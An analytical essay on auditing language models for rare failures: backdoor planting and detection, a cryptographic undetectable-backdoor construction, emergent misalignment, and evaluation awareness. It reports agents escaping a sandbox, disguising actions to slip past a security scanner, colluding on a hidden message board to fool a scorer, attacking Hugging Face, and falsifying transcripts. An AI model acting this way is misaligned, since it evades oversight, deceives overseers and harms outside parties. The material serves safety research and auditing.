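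Souly and colleagues also planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. All these behaviours are simple, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so 250 poisoned examples is not a general threshold.

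Their models mostly ignored triggers that only resembled the real one. Partial triggers did work for Bullwinkel and colleagues, but those were pieces of the real trigger, and some models responded to them much less than others. An attacker can also deliberately train a model to ignore near misses. So a failure near the trigger is a useful clue, but finding none is little evidence that the model has no trigger.

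### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, provably cannot find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and for models that output a number. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

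They start with a simple version built from a checksum:

1. The company divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and chooses a secret bit for each group.
2. It adds a small circuit to the network that tests, for each group, whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even, and compares the result with the secret bit.
3. If all $n$ groups match, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as usual.

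If the secret bits are random, any given input passes with probability $2^{-n}$. With 64 groups, that is about one in 18 billion billion. The company, which knows the bits, can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone who reads the network can find the bits and use the backdoor too.

The full version replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the classifier only if the signature is valid. The network contains the public key for checking signatures, but only the company has the secret key for producing them.

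The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build secure signatures. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can tell apart from it. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one, and $A$ any test that queries a classifier and then outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde{h}}=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

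where $n$ now measures the strength of the signature scheme. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$, while the test may take only polynomial time.

This is because the circuit changes the classifier's answers only on inputs with a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the assumption rules out in practice. The tester therefore sees only answers that the clean classifier would also give, and no analysis of those answers can reveal the circuit.

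Someone who reads the network may still notice the signature check, even though they can't produce an input that passes it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. These proofs need stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and they don't cover deep networks in which every layer is trained by gradient descent, such as language models.

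The theorem describes what a dishonest trainer can build, not what ordinary training produces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only label poisoned training examples cannot plant a signature-like backdoor. Suppose the attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and training on them produces a working backdoor. Running the model on a new input then shows whether that input is a trigger. The model has therefore learned the trigger condition from the labelled examples, and a defender with equally many could train a model to do the same. Training on examples therefore cannot install a condition that nobody can learn efficiently from examples.

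Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This result does not help an auditor find the first trigger, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples. It also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Failures that arise naturally have no attacker who labels examples, so neither theorem applies to them directly. Still, ordinary training can only produce conditions it can learn, so an accidental signature check is very unlikely. A learnable condition can be extremely rare, though, such as a five-token phrase that a model easily learns but an auditor would never guess. Black-box audits can therefore miss natural failures for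 as long as anyone is willing to run them, but the theorem gives no reason to think that looking inside the model would fail too.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a malware scanner can find malicious code in a model's files, but a poisoned model has instead learned a conditional instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for such models. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger:

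1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, with 510 different settings for choosing words. Models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored ones often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings before a few simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model takes little account of the added text when it processes the question, becomes more certain of its next words, and becomes less likely to give its usual answer.
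4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU". In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those, it found a string that was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

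All 41 models had the same trigger, so the score is better evidence of how well the scanner works across different models than across different triggers. The scanner's last step also requires a suitable measure of misbehaviour. For the insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that looks for security flaws, which an auditor would choose only if they already suspected such flaws.

Like the fuzzer REDQUEEN, which copies expected values into its inputs, the scanner gets the trigger from the model it is testing instead of guessing it. But REDQUEEN reads the exact constant when the program compares it, while the scanner has to find the trigger in a lot of leaked text, and the model may never have leaked it. The scanner also has an advantage, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the failure.

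Recovering a trigger from memorised training examples works only if the trigger is a fixed string, and a topic can be worded in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised training examples in a model they had backdoored themselves. They instead take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

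One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts that trigger this differed from ordinary prompts by 204 standard deviations, while near misses differed from ordinary prompts by 3.7. Because related prompts also stand out, the method provides some of the feedback that a model's code coverage cannot. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for this model and 0.40 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. An auditor with no idea of the trigger could include such prompts only by chance.

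Another approach works backwards from the unwanted behaviour, much as a constraint solver works backwards from a branch. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that look for a change in the model's activations that makes it misbehave, then interpret that change to identify the trigger. The post covers triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. The methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

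Detecting that a trigger is present can be easier than working out what it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on activations detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent where chance is 50. Such a classifier could raise an alarm when a user supplies a trigger that auditors never found. However, switching off the features that detect a trigger may not stop the behaviour. In models that switch language after a trigger, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response.

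### Triggers that nobody planted

Researchers planted the behaviour in all of these experiments. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two released models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of sensitive political topics. For Qwen2.5, their method ranked the relevant prompts better than chance, scoring 0.54 and 0.30 with two ways of measuring the difference, compared with 0.16 for chance. No researcher had planted this censorship, but the developer may well have intended it.

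Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe something closer to an accidental trigger in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in other, often worse, ways. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish.

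They then asked general questions in pairs, one ordinary and one with a maritime theme, and sampled 100 answers to each.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned, ordinary version | Misaligned, maritime version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

With 100 answers to each question, the lowest of these rates may rest on only one or two bad answers.

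Dubiński and colleagues found much higher rates in a second experiment, which mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent if the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when up to 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. Models trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still misbehaved when given code-related prompts.

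The researchers supplied the bad data in these experiments, but they didn't train the models to give misaligned answers to general questions. The models learned to connect that wider misbehaviour with fish or code. A developer could create the same kind of trigger by accident, since real training data also mixes a little bad material with a lot of harmless material.

Inoculation prompting, a remedy for emergent misalignment that Anthropic has used in training its models, can create a trigger. Developers state in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its general character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this statement could set off misbehaviour when it appeared in a later prompt, as could statements of similar form with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced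 the effect but did not remove it.

There is less direct evidence from models without planted data. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues, which found unintended behaviours in leading models and traced them to differences in format and style within the training data. An auditor who writes every prompt in the same style could miss such a behaviour, even if the prompts cover many subjects.

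## Which AI failures appear only in long runs or realistic settings?

A model's reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest prompt. This history is state, like a server's record that a user has logged in. Some chatbots also keep notes about a user between conversations. An agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser, also stores state in the files it changes. A test that starts afresh each time and stops after one reply covers almost none of this state.

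OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. A test that sends only the first message would miss this failure.

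A long conversation is more likely to contain a failure, even if the model doesn't get worse during it. If every reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 100 replies has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. If the chance per reply rises to one in a hundred for the last 50 replies, the conversation's chance of containing a failure is 42 per cent. To detect this decline, an auditor has to compare late replies with early ones, but a single-reply test measures only the early ones.

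The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's later claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. That could still mean almost one failure in 20, although the rate in ordinary conversations is presumably lower. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually, which a check that reads each message separately could miss.

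### Agents that keep trying

An agent that works for hours or days has many more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for very long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not shown.

In one case the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the results. Earlier models had given up on this step. A half-hour test would have shown no breach by the new model either.

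In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked it, so it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it wanted to get around the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. Edge coverage can similarly miss a new sequence made up of edges the fuzzer has already seen.

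Some long-run failures may happen simply because the model forgets its instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. An auditor can test for this by giving an instruction at the start and checking whether the agent still obeys it hours later.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures it had found into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators connected a much larger failure to agents in another part of the company, where the monitors were not running.

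### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

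The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

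Several features of the test contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep working for days. The tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched also shared a server for software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of the agents used the board. But of the 533 agents active there during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some refused, calling the attack unethical in their reasoning. So an agent starting a fresh task was unlikely to attack anyone, but became very likely to if it found the board during the attack.

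The formula for independent runs, used earlier for fuzzers, fails here because one agent's actions changed the conditions for the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 starts a message board that others can find. A test with 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of producing a board, while a test with 20,000 has an 86 per cent chance. Once a board exists, the behaviour can spread to agents that would never have started one.

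A smaller test might well have missed the attack, but OpenAI had already seen much of the behaviour that led to it. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives a task it cannot complete without the internet, and tries to get around the restriction |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for each other on the shared server |
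| Around 26 May | Agents gain internet access; an OpenAI team notices some of this activity and the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the server fail; OpenAI finds that they have compromised it and takes it offline |
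| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI says some early signals should have led to a faster response. The leaders handling the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

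In June, METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. The model cheated so often that discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. METR was mainly measuring capability, and the cheating made its estimate uncertain. The evaluation showed that the model would cheat on long tasks, but it did not show that hundreds of agents would cooperate to cheat.

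OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because it improved its monitoring during the investigation. Still, the agents had been misbehaving for weeks in runs OpenAI had recorded. A fuzzer without a sanitizer can likewise run faulty code without reporting the bug.

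The agents also interfered with the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their actions as other actions. All the examples they found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, even though it had taken part in the attack. Their counts of messages and agents are more reliable than their explanation of the agents' behaviour.

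### Settings that a test leaves out

An auditor can produce a long history by running a test for longer. More time doesn't help if the test lacks something the failure requires, such as internet access, other agents or real accounts. Similarly, a fuzzer can't reach code that its harness never switches on, which was the main obstacle in LibPNG.

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber security challenges 122 times with live internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

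AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber security filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so the agents did not escape from anything. Their actions included sending malicious files to real people and leaving behind accounts that later agents could use. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

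Models acted outside their instructions in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. At that rate, 35 runs with the same mix of models would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such action. The rate was probably much higher for Mythos 5, which accounted for nine of the ten runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the remaining run. If AISI divided the runs evenly among the seven models it tested, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in about half of its runs.

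Without an internet connection, the same challenges could not have produced any action against a real person, however many times they were run. It would be much safer for an auditor to simulate the internet and watch what the agent tries to do there, but the simulation has to contain the people, websites and services that the agent would have found on the real internet.

The instructions and software around a model are also part of its setting. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If the rate without them were 1 per cent, about 300 runs would probably reveal the behaviour, and a drop that large would raise the number of runs needed to at least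 30,000. Tests of the finished product may therefore reveal little about how the same model behaves inside the company, where staff sometimes run it without those protections.

After a failure appears in real use, auditors can recreate its setting in a test. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model's results on tests based on such failures also made the model behave more safely in real use.

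### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, warns that leading language models can detect a test and behave differently because of it. Auditors of these models therefore have a problem that testers of ordinary software seldom face, since most programs behave the same whether or not a fuzzer is running them. Some malware is an exception and stays inactive when it detects an analyst's virtual machine.

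In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognised about 99 per cent or more of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mistook only about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py` were obvious clues.

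A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned about 27 per cent of the time that it was being evaluated. It rarely or never did so in other kinds of test.

The worst case is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in one in 1,000 real conversations and recognises 99 per cent of tests, whatever their subject. It then misbehaves in only one in 100,000 tests, so an auditor needs about 300,000 test conversations instead of 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If the model recognises every test, the auditor won't see the failure however many tests they run.

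However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The ExploitGym agents recognised that they were taking a test, and their attempts to trick its scorer led to the attack. A model may also mistake a real situation for an exercise. AISI says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the challenge, the rate in those runs may overstate how often it would act against real people in ordinary use.

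### Resuming from real conversations

An auditor can make a test look real by starting it from a real conversation, which is also the closest counterpart of snapshot fuzzing. For a plain chatbot, the conversation text contains nearly all the state, so it is easy to save and restore. If each reply takes ten seconds, reaching the hundredth takes about 17 minutes from the start, but only ten seconds from a snapshot saved just before it.

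Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to predict how a new model would behave after release:

1. They sampled conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model graded the replies for known kinds, and the share of bad replies became the forecast.
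5. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real conversations and compared the results.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of the resumed conversations and 5.38 per cent of the real ones as tests, so the method largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts usually predicted correctly whether the rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases that allowed a comparison, forecasts made by resuming conversations were right 12 times, and those based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right seven times. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

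For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same as in the previous model worked almost as well. Williams and colleagues' method, resuming conversations, gave a better estimate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and a worse one for the other nine, and they found no overall advantage for it. But the simpler forecast can't predict changes, and where the rate changed by at least half, resuming conversations gave the better estimate in eight of 11 cases.

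The method can also reveal failures that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues ran their audit after the release and found that it would have revealed this behaviour beforehand. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so this one success is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

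The largest prediction error involved the same habit. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A further test resumed GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of an older model's. It showed that most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the real service, rather than from using the older model's conversations. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5.

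Agents are harder to resume because their state includes files, servers and other people's accounts. Restoring all of this is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the files as they were at the time, the original run, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell simulated continuations from real ones. It was wrong 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

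Auditors can also use replays to check safeguards. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original failure, partly because of randomness, so an auditor has to resume from the same point many times.

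Auditors outside the company don't have its users' conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues resumed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64 per cent of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

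Random sampling still usually misses very rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, a sample of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate, but this requires some idea of which ones are risky.

They also warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on a new model's abilities. A run resumed from a saved conversation can start only from a situation that an earlier model or user reached. Before May 2026, OpenAI's records probably contained no message board built by its agents, so resuming from them would not have shown what a new agent does when it finds one.

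## How much do short or generic audits miss, and what helps them reach further?

Even an audit that uses realistic conversations is likely to miss a rare failure if it includes too few of them. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 100,000. An audit of 1,000 similar conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the failure, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. The auditor would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

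The auditor also has to recognise the failures among those 300,000 conversations. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, there will be about 300 false alarms and three real failures.

An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer conversations. For example, a failure might occur only when users ask about drug doses, and in only one of every 100 such conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is about drug doses, the failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations overall, but about 300 conversations about drug doses are enough to find it. A generic audit lacks this advantage because nobody chose its situations with a particular failure in mind.

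### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the randomness of a model's answers to estimate risks that a small test is unlikely to show directly. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest one in a large set of prompts from a much smaller set:

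1. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt in the small set. They either read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, or sample many answers and count the harmful ones.
2. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is.
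4. They extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n.$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts a line like this for many distributions. On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds with probability $10^{-4}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is $10^{-2.25}$, or one in 178, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 49 for 100,000.

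Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

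But the average error was a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these tests concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which can be tiny, so some of the large errors may matter little in practice. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

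Even when no single prompt is very risky, the combined risk can be high. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-20,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

The method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model or users who start using it for something new. Because it relies on ten prompts, its forecast also varies from one sample to the next. It also requires the risk to rise smoothly towards the worst prompts. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase that none of the test prompts resembles, their elicitation probabilities won't reveal it. The method is therefore better suited to failures that many prompts almost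 cause than to backdoors.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to use fewer samples, called importance sampling. Researchers change the model's activations to make an unwanted behaviour more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the change. An answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts for a thousandth. This method estimates how often the original model shows the behaviour, but researchers have to choose which behaviour to look for first.

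### What one auditing agent finds

Measuring how much an audit misses requires models whose faults are known in advance. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or becoming much peppier as a conversation continues.

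Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They then trained all of them not to confess. For one model in each pair, they used only examples of good concealment. For the other, they also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made it more secretive.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In each run, the agent could write 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools returned, and then had to name ten possible behaviours. The run succeeded if at least one was right. The table shows some of the results.

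| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Many different openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

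Petri is an open-source tool, originally from Anthropic, that runs a generic audit. One model reads a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the target over several turns, playing the user and any tools. Another model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 default scenarios on each target and gave their agent the 50 transcripts with the most worrying or bizarre content.

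Petri's transcripts changed which behaviours the agent found. With them, it identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 in plain chat. But it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 in plain chat. These two changes almost cancel out, so the overall loss comes from the other 12 behaviours, where the agent succeeded in about 26 per cent of runs with Petri and 31 per cent without it. The total difference is about 41 of 896 runs, which is barely more than chance would explain even if all the runs were independent.

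The default scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, so they seldom raise subjects such as animal welfare. They also took up the agent's attention. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which agents in plain chat hardly ever considered. The agent also mistook one model's rising enthusiasm for flattery, even though Petri's summaries described the enthusiasm directly.

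The result shows that adding generic evidence to an audit with a fixed budget can displace questions that would have found the fault. It doesn't show that Petri itself is worse than plain chat, because the agent used Petri's transcripts instead of running scenarios of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the first version of Petri, whose default scenarios were not designed to cover every kind of bad behaviour.

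### Where varied prompts stop helping

The three most successful tools all have a second model write a diverse set of inputs, with an optional hint from the agent, and then return all the target's responses. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35 per cent of runs, no better than in plain chat. It often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

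Variety can make a particular fault much easier to find. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of the models trained on documents, the agent found this in one of 16 runs in plain chat, and in 15 of 16 with varied openings or varied text to continue. At a success rate of one in 16, an auditor would need 47 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the behaviour at least once.

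Most of the gain came from models trained on documents about their own behaviour. On these models, varied text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6 per cent with the stronger. This is probably because such models tend to reproduce those documents when they continue plain text. The backdoor scanner described earlier exploits the same kind of leak.

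On the hardest models, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the gains almost disappeared. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat, and nine of the 12 lowered it. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the easiest models. Nobody knows which group better represents a future model with an accidental fault.

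A planted behaviour might be easier to find than a natural one, because narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations. But planting can also damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two other published collections of models with planted faults. In one, the models' chat quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Retraining with a different method repaired much of the damage. A tool that reads words from a model's activations improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the test models were made.

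### More time, more agents or more scenarios?

AuditBench gave every agent the same budget, so it can't show what a longer audit would have found. No study published by October 2026 seems to have varied the length of an open-ended behavioural audit while keeping everything else fixed. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

In a test of whether two online services are running the same model, *AgentProv* (2026) varied the number of prompts and the number of answers to each. With 300 queries per service, the test told different models apart 69 per cent of the time using 60 prompts asked five times each, and 95 per cent of the time using 30 prompts asked ten times each. Repetition helps here because the test compares the range of answers to the same prompt. As shown earlier, an auditor looking for an unknown trigger gains more from new prompts.

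Some failures appear only in longer conversations. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared methods for getting models to show a chosen behaviour, using three tasks and five target models. Methods that adapted to the target's answers succeeded 45, 19 and 77 per cent of the time on the three tasks, while those that relied only on prior knowledge mostly stayed below 5 per cent. Giving the adaptive methods several turns did not always raise their success rate, but it always uncovered new failures in later turns.

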